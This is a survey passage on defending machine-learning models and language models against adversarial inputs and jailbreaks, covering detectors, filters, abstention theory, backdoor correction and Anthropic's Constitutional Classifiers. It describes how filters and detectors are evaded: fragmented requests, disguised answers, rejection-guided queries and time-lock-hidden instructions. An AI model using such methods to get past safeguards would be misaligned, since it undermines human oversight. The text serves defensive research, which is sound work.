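An attacker can force far more mistakes if the learner is allowed to make only one kind. A system that must never block harmless data can flag something only if every remaining signature would flag it. Venkataraman and colleagues show that an attacker who leaves out one decoy at a time can then cause n × (r − 1) missed attacks, or 10,230 in the example. A system that must never miss an attack has to block anything that might match. Each harmless item it blocks may rule out only one of the rⁿ combinations, so the attacker can force about 10³⁰ false alarms.

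These bounds hold for any learning algorithm, even if all the labels it receives are correct. They are much lower when the attack's patterns rarely occur together in normal traffic. If at most half of the patterns occur together there, an attacker can be sure of forcing only about 10 mistakes in the example on a learner that uses a weighted sum of patterns. A known algorithm comes close to the general bound, so the learner eventually finds the signature, but only because the true signature stays fixed. A fixed signature is plausible for a worm that exploits one particular bug, but a jailbreak has no bytes that it must contain, and its author can switch to a different approach.

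### Storing strategies instead of texts

Recent defences that store known attacks try to match an attack's method, which changes less than its wording. *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to summarise the strategy of each known jailbreak, such as assigning the model a role without ethical rules. The system summarises every new request in the same way, finds the closest stored strategies and gives them to a language model, which decides whether to block the request. *AgentAntibody* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for prompt injection, storing what each instruction is meant to achieve, how it exerts influence and how it affects the user's task.

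Both teams also tested their systems with the original text in the store. Xiang and colleagues tested theirs on jailbreaks they had altered in eight ways, including translation and encoding.

| Defence | Attacks | Attack success, raw text stored | Attack success, strategy stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Altered versions of known jailbreaks | 21.6% | 5.7% |
| Weng and colleagues | Injections in AgentDojo | 10.4% | 3.8% |
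| Weng and colleagues | Injections in longer, open-ended tasks | 27.5% | 11.7% |
| Weng and colleagues | Injections that fit the task but break a user's unstated rule | 100% | 2.5% |

Much of the protection comes from the language model that reads the matches. When Xiang and colleagues removed its final judgement and blocked every request close enough to an entry, attack success rose from 5.7 to 35.4 per cent, and the share of harmless requests blocked rose from 2.2 to 36.3 per cent. In *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025) stored a model's internal activations instead of text. Their lookup alone caught 95 per cent of one family of automatically generated jailbreaks but none of the encoded requests. Adding two language-model agents to check the result raised detection of encoded requests to 60 per cent.

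These extra checks take far longer than the lookup. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), computing an embedding took 7.5 to 14.3 milliseconds, and finding its nearest neighbour took 0.9 to 4.5. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) report in *GuardrailAgent* that checking a request took 6.8 seconds and checking the answer took another 3.6, mostly spent waiting for an outside language model. An ordinary request passes through both checks and costs about $0.009, or $9,000 per million requests. The system searches about 2,400 stored jailbreaks and summaries of 30 research papers. It detected 93.1 per cent of jailbreaks from the request alone and wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of harmless requests. However, most of the test attacks came from families that the store already covered, and the system detected only 70 to 91 per cent of attacks from two methods that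 refine each prompt individually.

### Adding an entry

The clearest advantage of stored responses over training is in how they are updated. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores 50,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. The system puts the four closest examples in front of the user's request so that the model has refusals to imitate, but it doesn't block anything itself. To cover a new attack, the defender applies it to a few harmful requests, generates refusals and stores their embeddings. For two of three new attacks, 8 to 16 entries were enough for the search to find the right examples nearly every time.

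With 100 entries per attack, one attack's average success rate on new prompts of the same kind fell from 58.3 to 9.7 per cent, and another's fell from 53.4 to 20.4 per cent. The models' scores on general tests hardly changed. Answering one set of exam questions took 81 seconds instead of 49, and the search network needed 29 gigabytes of graphics memory, about as much as the language model itself.

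A store can also start empty. Chang and colleagues' system detected 3.3 per cent of jailbreaks with an empty store and 80 per cent after processing about 90 of them. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, the cumulative attack success rate fell from 35.0 per cent after five attacks to 6.1 per cent after 80, with an average of only 2.4 entries in the store. Their system learned from users' reports of missed attacks. The attacks came from fixed benchmarks, so no attacker adapted to the new entries.

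Chang and colleagues tested one kind of adaptation. A language model replaced words in 1,440 jailbreaks, for up to 20 rounds each, to try to make them unlike any stored prompt. Of the reworded jailbreaks, 16.1 per cent got past the lookup, but only 3.3 per cent got past the whole input check, and 1.4 per cent produced a harmful answer. The original versions had produced harmful answers more often, at 4.9 per cent, probably because the rewording made the jailbreaks less effective. The result shows that a second check can make up for a weak lookup. It is weaker evidence about a determined attacker, because the rewording targeted only the lookup and not the complete system.

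New strategies remain the main gap. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their defence cannot stop an attack whose strategy is missing from the store. Chang and colleagues' system collects new entries from public datasets, research papers, and attacks that pass the input check but are caught by the output check. If an attack gets past both checks, the system stores nothing, and the same prompt will keep working until somebody reports it.

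## Is recognising an attack easier than withstanding it?

A collection of known attacks does not help against a new strategy, so many researchers have looked for signs that all attacks share. A detector that uses such signs seems to have an easier task than a robust classifier, because it only has to notice that something is wrong and abstain (give no answer), while the classifier must work out what an altered picture originally showed. For small changes to images, this advantage is real but limited. If computing time doesn't matter, a detector can withstand changes at most about twice as large as a classifier can.

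### Ten detectors, all defeated

By 2017, most attempts to classify attacked images correctly had failed, and researchers had begun trying to detect such images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Some were second neural networks trained to separate attacked images from natural ones, and others ran statistical tests or blurred the image. The attacker either did not know about the detector, knew how its developers had trained it, or knew all its parameters.

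Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was in use. All ten failed against an attacker who knew everything about them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits.

One detector added an eleventh category, for attacked pictures, to a digit classifier. It caught 98.5 per cent of attacks computed on the original classifier. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the new classifier, and it succeeded every time, with the average change to a picture growing only from 2.05 to 2.26 in Euclidean length. On CIFAR-10 the method was weak even against attackers who didn't know about it, because catching 70 per cent of attacks meant flagging 40 per cent of natural pictures. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the supposed signs of an adversarial example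 were not intrinsic to such examples.

### From a detector to a classifier

The failure of ten detectors doesn't prove that others will fail, but Tramèr (2022) gave a more general reason to doubt them in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He proved that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, although the classifier may be far too slow to run.

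A detector is robust on a picture if it labels the unaltered picture correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. The condition on the unaltered picture rules out a detector that rejects everything. The new classifier first runs the detector on its input and repeats any label the detector gives. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches all the points within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and answers with that point's label. The proof that this works takes four steps:

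1. Take a picture x with correct label y, on which the detector is robust. The attacker submits an altered version x̂, at most ε/2 away from x.
2. If the detector accepts x̂, it gives the label y, because x̂ is within ε of x.
3. If the detector rejects x̂, the search is certain to find an accepted point, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂.
4. The search may find some other accepted point, x′. The distance from x to x̂ is at most ε/2, and so is the distance from x̂ to x′, so x′ is within ε of x. The detector therefore labels x′ as y too.

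The classifier is therefore correct on every picture where the detector is robust, so its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the detector's at ε.

For example, suppose each input is a single number, with unaltered cats at 0 and unaltered dogs at 10. A detector answers "cat" from −1 to 1 and "dog" from 9 to 11, and rejects everything else. It is robust for ε = 8, because a cat moved to 8 is still short of the dog region. An attacker moves a cat by ε/2, to 4. The detector rejects this input, so the classifier searches the points within ε/2 of it, from 0 to 8. The only accepted points in that range lie between 0 and 1, so the classifier correctly answers "cat".

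No classifier could do as well as this detector at ε = 8. An input at 5 might be a cat the attacker moved up or a dog the attacker moved down, so any label is wrong in one of the two cases. The detector can reject the input without deciding which it was. Similarly, an error-correcting code can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that one can turn a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input whenever some point within ε/2 of it gets a different label. It also rejects unaltered pictures that lie near a decision boundary, so its guaranteed accuracy on unaltered pictures is only the classifier's robust accuracy.

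### Checking published claims

The theorem lets researchers compare a new detector's results with the much better tested results for classifiers. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. The table shows four of his comparisons. Each lists the accuracy that the detector's reported results imply and the accuracy of the best classifier he knew of at half the distance.

| Data | Attacker's limit for the detector | Detector's claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier's robust accuracy at half that limit |
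|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel value | 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 per pixel value | 76% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 66% | 79% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a classifier better than any then known, usually by a wide margin. (The last row shows one of the two exceptions.) None of the 12 papers mentioned such a breakthrough. The claims were more likely wrong, since most of the developers had not tried adaptive attacks. One paper reported detecting attacks on handwritten digits at a distance of 8.9, more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom can often submit a genuine picture of another digit, which has nothing suspicious about it.

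Certified results fit the theorem much better. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in the comparison had 39 per cent robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37 per cent at 8/255.

### Why efficient detectors remain possible

The theorem does not rule out a fast and reliable detector. The robust classifier it derives from a detector has to search a region with thousands of dimensions for a point the detector accepts, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently for a deep network. A fast detector would therefore imply only that a slow robust classifier exists, which may well be true.

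Detection can also be much easier than robust classification at the same distance. In the cipher task described earlier, no efficient learner can find a robust classifier if the cipher is secure. But a detector only has to check the first value, which gives the label, and reject the input if that value is not exactly +0.1 or −0.1. This works because an attacker limited to changes of 0.1 cannot turn one into the other.

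Tramèr doubts that slow computation would help much on real images, because the limiting factor seems to be data. His construction uses no extra training examples, so limits on what a classifier can learn from a given amount of data also apply to detectors at twice the distance. These limits include the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues and the trade-off between robustness to different perturbation types. The argument requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. The usual measure for stickers placed on an image lacks this property, and jailbreaks have no agreed distance measure.

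*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a fast detector with a guarantee. It uses the classifier's margin, the gap between its highest score and the next highest. If scores can change only at a limited rate, a picture that a small alteration has just pushed across a boundary must have a small margin. The detector rejects every picture whose margin is below a threshold, whatever method the attacker used. The drawback is that it also rejects unaltered pictures with margins that small.

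Many unaltered pictures also have small margins, so the detector can wrongly reject them. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, with changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5, one version of the detector rejected 93.6 per cent of unaltered pictures. Adversarial training widened the network's margins and reduced this to 32.2 per cent, while the detector still caught at least 99 per cent of attacks. So detection improved because the classifier had become harder to fool. The guarantee is also incomplete for standard networks, where the rate of change has to be estimated from each input. In tests on the CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every attack, but the proof covered only 62 to 82 per cent of them.

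### Can a fast filter protect a slow model?

Filters for language models, like those that Nasr and colleagues defeated, are usually much smaller and faster than the model they protect, to keep costs down. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no fast filter can work for every model if time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that its sender can make quickly but that takes a set amount of computation to open. In the best-known design, the solver repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. The sender chose n as the product of two primes and can use them to take a shortcut. For a puzzle of a billion squarings, the sender needs only a few thousand multiplications. The solver is believed to need all billion, one after another, so extra processors don't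 help.

Honest users can phrase a request in a vast number of ways, and this gives an attacker room to hide a puzzle. The argument, in general terms, is as follows:

1. The attacker locks a harmful instruction in a puzzle that looks like a string of random bits.
2. The attacker uses those bits, in place of real random choices, to generate an innocent-looking prompt.
3. A filter that could tell such prompts from innocent ones could also tell the puzzle from random bits. By assumption, this takes more time than the filter has.
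4. The model has more time. It recovers the bits from the prompt, opens the puzzle and follows the instruction.

A useful filter has to let innocent prompts through. If it passes 99 per cent of them, it must also pass about 99 per cent of the attacker's prompts.

Ball and colleagues proved a related result for filters that read the model's answers, and this one holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It concerns harm that becomes apparent only later, in the world. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients. For the proof, they construct a model and a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can compute.

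The model in the prompt theorem is contrived. It contains a special mode for finding and opening hidden puzzles, and no developer would knowingly build one like it. Ball and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. In 2016, for instance, thieves took more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw once considered a theoretical curiosity. In a later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they add that an outside body imposing a filter without seeing a model's internals needs one that works for every model, so a single counterexample is enough to rule it out.

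That reply is sound against anyone who promises a universal filter, but it gives much less reason to think a filter will fail for a particular model, because developers can test that model for unwanted abilities and train them away. The prompt theorem also doesn't cover a filter with as much computing time as the model, or a monitor that watches the model's internal state, which can look after the model has solved the puzzle. Ball and colleagues similarly conclude that auditors should have access to a model's internals and that safety checks cannot use far less computation than the model does.

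In experiments reported in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt (2026) found that the rate of harmful outputs fell as filters used more computation but levelled off above zero. This is consistent with a limit on filtering, though more ordinary weaknesses in the filters could also explain it.

### Guarantees for a model that may abstain

Abstention allows guarantees that would otherwise be impossible. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) let the attacker submit any inputs, however different from ordinary ones. The learner may abstain, and it receives a batch of unlabelled test inputs before answering any of them.

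Their simplest example uses numbers as inputs. The true rule labels everything between two unknown points as positive and everything else as negative. Suppose the training examples at 3, 4 and 6 are positive and those at 1 and 9 are negative. The learner can be sure that numbers from 3 to 6 are positive and that numbers up to 1 or from 9 upwards are negative. If it abstains in the gaps from 1 to 3 and from 6 to 9, it makes no mistakes.

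If all the training examples are negative, the positive interval could be in any gap between them. A learner that abstained in every gap would be useless, so it can abstain only in gaps that contain more than, say, five test inputs and answer "negative" everywhere else. The true interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most five mistakes. This works only because the learner sees the whole batch of test inputs before answering. Otherwise, an attacker who found one mistake could submit the same input thousands of times. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that unlabelled test inputs are provably necessary for such a guarantee.

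The general algorithm starts with an ordinary classifier, h, trained on n labelled examples. The attacker sees h, then chooses the n test inputs. The algorithm looks for a rival classifier in the same family that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share α of the test inputs. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats until it can find no such rival. The true rule belongs to the family and agrees with h on the training examples, so if h were still wrong on more than a share α of the test inputs, the true rule would be a rival and the algorithm would not have stopped. Unaltered inputs are fairly unlikely to be rejected because they come from the same source as the training examples, which the algorithm never rejects.

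With high probability, both the share of test inputs that the learner gets wrong and the share of unaltered inputs that it rejects are at most about

α = √( (2v/n) × log₂(2n) )

where v is the VC dimension of the family, the measure of richness introduced earlier. With v = 10 and 100,000 training examples, α is about 6 per cent. For linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 pictures, v is 3,072, and the same guarantee would take about 45 million labelled examples and as many test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some families, α cannot shrink faster than about √(v/n).

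The guarantee holds only if the family contains a perfectly accurate rule, that rule stays the same after training, and the learner can efficiently find the classifier with the fewest errors on any set of examples. It also puts no fixed limit on how many altered inputs the learner rejects. An attacker who alters half the batch may make the learner reject that entire half, which avoids wrong answers without recovering the correct labels.

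### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Most deployed systems can't wait for a batch, so later work considers an attacker who inserts inputs into a stream of ordinary ones, without the learner knowing which are which. A wrong answer always counts as an error, but an abstention counts as one only on an ordinary input. After each input, the learner sees the correct label, which the attacker cannot falsify.

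Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, show that much depends on whether the learner knows what ordinary inputs look like. If it knows their exact distribution, it can get through a stream of T inputs with at most

v × log(1 + T) / log(4/3)

mistakes and, on average, no more than two abstentions on ordinary inputs. With v = 10 and a million inputs, that is about 480 mistakes, however many inputs the attacker inserts. If the learner doesn't know the distribution, the best balance makes both kinds of error grow like √(v × T), which is about 3,200 in this example before constant factors. That result assumes an attacker who plans all the insertions in advance. For attackers who adapt as they go, the researchers have comparable guarantees only for certain families, including linear classifiers.

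Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, showed why not knowing the distribution leads to so many errors. For a million inputs, their construction uses 1,000 blocks of 1,000, each drawn from a different source. One block is ordinary traffic, and the attacker made up the rest. The learner cannot tell which block is real, so every abstention has a one in 1,000 chance of being an error. Answering carries a similar risk, so the expected total is on the order of 1,000 errors whatever the learner does.

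### Correction without detection

A defender can sometimes correct faults in a model without knowing whether there are any. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to backdoors, which are faults that a dishonest developer plants in a model so that it misbehaves on chosen inputs. Earlier work had shown that a developer can hide some backdoors so well that detecting them would require breaking standard cryptography. The researchers compare their approach to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

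The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, dropping any hundreds, but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of questions. To find 37 + 48, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 37 + 60, which is 97, and 48 − 60, which wraps round to 88. The user then asks for 97 + 88 and gets 85. All three answers are correct about 61 per cent of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certain to be right even if the program always gets 37 + 48 wrong.

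Goldwasser and colleagues do something similar for models that predict a number, when the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. For an input x, they choose two random points on a straight line through x, query the model at both, and extend the line between its outputs to x. They repeat this and take the median. Each point, taken alone, looks like a random ordinary input, so a model that is accurate on most inputs will usually be correct at both. Randomised smoothing would not help here, because it queries the model at points close to x, and a dishonest developer can corrupt the model's outputs throughout that neighbourhood.

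The correction needs no new training data, but it magnifies small errors. For inputs with 3,072 values, the basic method guarantees a given precision only if the model's answers are about 60,000 times more precise than that on most inputs. The researchers also have methods for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

The defender can check that the model is accurate on average by testing it on a random sample. The assumption that the true answers have a particular structure is stronger. Labels of photographs, for example, are not close to a linear function of the pixels. The methods for linear functions and polynomials also require knowing how ordinary inputs are distributed. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models.

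## How well does detecting attacks and then responding work in practice?

Theorems limit what a detector can guarantee about a single input, but the operator of an online service sees a stream of requests, knows which account sent each one, and can change the defence from one day to the next. In tests on language models, such defences have greatly reduced the number of successful attacks, though they also raised some false alarms. They depend on somebody noticing each new attack and on the operator still controlling the model.

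When a system detects an attack, it can refuse the request, correct the output or block the account while the attacker is still connected. This limits what that attacker gets. Engineers can also collect examples of the attack, use them to update the detector or the model, and check that the update hasn't broken anything else. This takes hours or weeks, but it can also stop other people from reusing the attack.

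Fast responses can be milder than a refusal. When a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5 instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Opus 5 is less capable in biology and so less useful to a malicious user. Anthropic also bills users for some blocked requests, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

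### What the error rates mean at scale

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others:

caught attacks = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000

Only about one flag in 530 is a real attack. At two minutes per flag, a person would need about 1,670 hours to check one day's flags. Refusing every flagged request automatically avoids that work but turns away 50,000 legitimate requests a day. If a second, more careful check clears 99 per cent of the false alarms and confirms 95 per cent of the real attacks, it leaves about 500 false alarms and 90 confirmed attacks.

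A detection rate of 95 per cent also gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If the detector blocks each try with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 60 tries is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Suppose the operator bans the account at the third block. The attacker fails if the first three tries fail, so the chance of success drops to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. But an attacker with 20 accounts has 60 tries again, and the chance returns to 95 per cent. Bans also affect honest users. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests triggers five false alarms on average and has about an 88 per cent chance of being banned. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent, that chance is 1.4 per cent.

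Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are harder to get past a defence than others and attackers learn from failures. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured the effect of repeated attempts on two small models. Their defence marks the user's text as data, adds a safety reminder, and has the model review its own answer in a fresh context. On Qwen2.5-7B, a fixed set of attacks succeeded for 9.7 per cent of the harmful requests, and an attacker with ten attempts succeeded for 45.0 per cent. Ten independent attempts at 9.7 per cent would have succeeded for 64 per cent, so some requests kept failing. In a sample of 100 requests, an attacker who never saw the model's replies still succeeded on 41. Most of the attacker's gain therefore came from repeated attempts, which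 bans are meant to limit, though the researchers did not test bans.

### Looking for an attack across queries

An attacker with black-box access to an image classifier usually finds an adversarial example by submitting many slightly different versions of a picture and watching how the answers change. Each version may look harmless, but honest users rarely send thousands of near-copies. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, built a detector that looks for such near-copies. For each picture, the program does the following:

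1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes very small changes, and writes them in one long row.
2. It slides a window along the row and computes a hash of the values in each position, using a secret number. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a window of 20 gives 3,053 hashes.
3. It keeps the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order as the picture's fingerprint.
4. It flags the picture if more than 25 of these hashes match those of any one earlier picture.

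Changing one pixel value alters at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes, so near-copies usually have almost the same fingerprint. Without the secret number, an attacker cannot work out which parts of the picture the fingerprint depends on. Comparing fingerprints is fast, and a million of them take up about 2 gigabytes.

Li and colleagues tested a detector called Blacklight against five attacks on four kinds of images. The attacks typically needed hundreds to tens of thousands of queries. Blacklight detected four of them after two to seven queries on average, and the fifth after 19 to 48, while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.1 per cent of ordinary images. When Blacklight rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. An earlier detector cleared its memory after each detection because its designers assumed that banning the account would end the attack. It flagged fewer than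 2 per cent of the attack queries, and attackers who switched accounts succeeded 78 to 100 per cent of the time.

The researchers also tried to evade their own detector, Blacklight. An attacker who paused after every rejection and waited for the daily reset of the fingerprint store would have needed about three years. Blacklight did less well against a simulated attacker who could compute perfect gradients and needed only about three queries, catching 81 per cent of those attacks.

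In 2023, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*) designed attacks that use rejections to estimate how different two queries must be to avoid rejection, then choose later queries accordingly. Against Blacklight and similar detectors, this raised success rates from almost zero to almost 100 per cent on several image collections. Query matching also offers little protection against someone who develops the attack on a substitute model and submits only the finished picture.

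### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

For language models, some of the most detailed public results come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that names permitted topics, such as school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers for these topics, and the team makes more by translating them, rephrasing them and disguising them in the style of known jailbreaks. The team then trains two classifiers on the examples. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it before it is finished. To cover a new kind of harm, the developers edit the constitution and retrain the classifiers.

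The main aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Someone without expertise would need many correct answers to make a weapon, so an occasional forbidden answer matters less than a method that reliably gets them.

In the first test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype, for prizes of up to $15,000. They had to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No submission got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. However, the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for commercial use.

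An improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics. On a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks, it reduced the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and refused an additional 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase in refusals was larger for questions about chemistry.

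In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. According to its web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days. Over the last two, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an easier task than real attackers because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, the company could have investigated accounts that kept triggering the classifiers and updated the defence after a successful attack.

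*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further tests. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through a longer text in harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. Both methods tended to make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one such attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74 per cent to 32 per cent, and another cut it to 49 per cent.

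The researchers first replaced the separate request and answer checks with one exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together. This needed 50 per cent more computation, so they put a classifier that needs less computation in front, and the exchange classifier read only the exchanges that the first one flagged. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a second classifier, and the system combines their scores. At 10 million exchanges a day, the second classifier would read about 550,000 and the system would refuse about 5,000.

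| System | Computation, relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, recalibrated | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here means an attack that gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1 per cent as much computation as the model it guards.

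The saving in computation is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the older design's rate, testers would have found 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The tests also used different questions, prizes and guarded models. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Testers in the prize programme found none for the two-classifier system either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

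Anthropic accepted more false alarms with Fable 5, acknowledging at launch that it had deliberately made the safeguards stricter than would be ideal. The company describes a wider "safety margin", a band of harmless and low-risk requests that the classifiers block to be surer of catching dangerous ones. The false alarms mainly affect certain users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that with the safeguards active, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent. A refusal rate averaged over all traffic can hide such a loss, because few ordinary requests resemble these questions.

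### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

Updating a defence after an attack helps only if a few examples are enough to stop the attack's many variants. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark to test this. It uses six known jailbreak strategies, such as encoding a request or leading up to it over several turns. The defender sees a few successful examples of each strategy and updates the defence. The benchmark then measures how often new attacks succeed, both those similar to the examples and those that change the strategy, for instance by using a different code.

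The researchers use a language model to generate more jailbreaks from the observed examples. The model summarises how a jailbreak works, then writes new ones in the same style for other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. The researchers tried five ways of using these examples, and the best was to retrain the input filter, a separate model that checks each request, on a mixture of generated jailbreaks and harmless requests.

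With one observed example of each attack strategy, the retrained filter reduced attack success by 99.6 per cent on similar attacks and 93.6 per cent on dissimilar ones, averaged over three guarded models. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. The filter needed the generated examples to work this well. When it was trained only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, about 12 per cent of attacks of both kinds combined succeeded, compared with 1.3 per cent when it was trained on the full set of generated examples. Blocking with automatically written text patterns also worked well on similar attacks, but much less well on dissimilar ones.

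Even the dissimilar attacks were variants of the six strategies, and the researchers chose them in advance, so the benchmark doesn't measure what happens when an attacker studies the updated filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the updates work may be able to design attacks that get around them. KataGo's developer also trained the Go program on known attacks, but new variants of the ring attack still beat it.

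### Setting a deadline for recovery

Dai, Xiang and colleagues, who want defences to recover quickly from new attacks, give this goal a formal definition. Suppose that attackers start using a new type of attack at time t′. A defence has adversarial resilience if it meets four conditions:

- At t′, its error rate on previously seen attack types is at most δₖ.
- At t′, its error rate with the new type included is at most δᵤ, which may be larger than δₖ.
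- By t′ + Δt, its error rate with the new type included is at most δₖ again.
- Its error rate on unaltered inputs never exceeds a separate limit, δ_c.

For example, suppose δₖ is 10 per cent, δᵤ is 40 per cent and the recovery time Δt is two days. If attackers submit 1,000 altered inputs a day, all of the new type, up to 800 may succeed before the defence recovers, and up to 100 a day afterwards. Reducing the recovery time to two hours would lower the 800 to about 33, even without improving the initial defence.

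These conditions are hard to meet. The defender sees altered inputs without their correct labels and may have only a few, whereas adversarial training usually needs many. Attackers can corrupt the update by submitting misleading inputs (poisoning). Training on a new attack can also weaken the model's resistance to older ones. Dai, Xiang and colleagues therefore propose starting with an easier problem, in which the defender learns exactly what changes each new attack type allows and can generate labelled examples from the original training data.

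*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this easier problem. The method trains a network on one attack type, then briefly fine-tunes it whenever another appears. Both stages add a term to the training loss that penalises the network when the current training attack moves its scores far from those for the unaltered picture. This term is similar to variation regularisation, which instead measures the distance between the scores for two altered versions of the picture.

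The supporting theorem no longer requires the new perturbation set to contain the old one, so keeping the scores steady should also reduce forgetting when training switches to a different kind of attack.

The experiment used CIFAR-10 and four attack types that arrived one after another. Each update mixed old and new attacks, using whichever types the network got wrong more often. The table gives accuracy when the attacker can use the most effective of all four types on each picture, including types the network has not yet trained on.

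| Latest attack type in training | Accuracy without the added term | Accuracy with it | Training time with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of limited Euclidean length | 1.2% | 31.3% | 17.2 hours |
| Spatial distortions | 13.8% | 15.3% | 3.5 hours |
| Changes of limited size per pixel | 28.6% | 35.5% | 2.9 hours |
| Recolouring | 29.4% | 34.9% | 3.4 hours |

With the added term, the network had most of its final robustness before any update. The first update then halved its robustness, because training on spatial distortions weakened it against per-pixel changes. Fine-tuning on the newest attack alone did far worse, ending at 2.5 per cent robustness without the added term.

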